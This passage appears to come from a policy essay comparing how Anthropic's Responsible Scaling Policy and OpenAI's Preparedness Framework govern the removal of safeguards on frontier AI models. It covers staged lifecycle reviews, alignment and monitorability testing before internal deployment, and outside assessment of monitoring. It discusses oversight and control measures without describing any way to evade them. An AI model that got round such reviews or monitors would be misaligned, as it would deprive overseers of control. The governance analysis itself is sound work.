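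According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specified safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace. The change leaves fewer fixed requirements that removing a safeguard could violate.

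Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI is changing these rules. In August 2026, it described the original framework as obsolete for models that can hack by themselves, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases, which make a complete argument from the evidence, as a goal.

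OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. Moving from research to internal use removes a safeguard, because the model leaves its isolated environment and gains access to the internet and the company's messages and source code. Before that move, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of internal coding work. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

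This resembles a staged removal that OpenAI repeats for each model. But the reviews assess whether a model and its remaining protections are ready for the next stage, not how much harm one protection still prevents. It is also unclear whether dropping a filter from a model already on sale would trigger a review. So neither company's rules set a standard for removal, which would include a margin and a comparison of the system with and without the safeguard.

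Outsiders may soon be better able to ask for that comparison. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.
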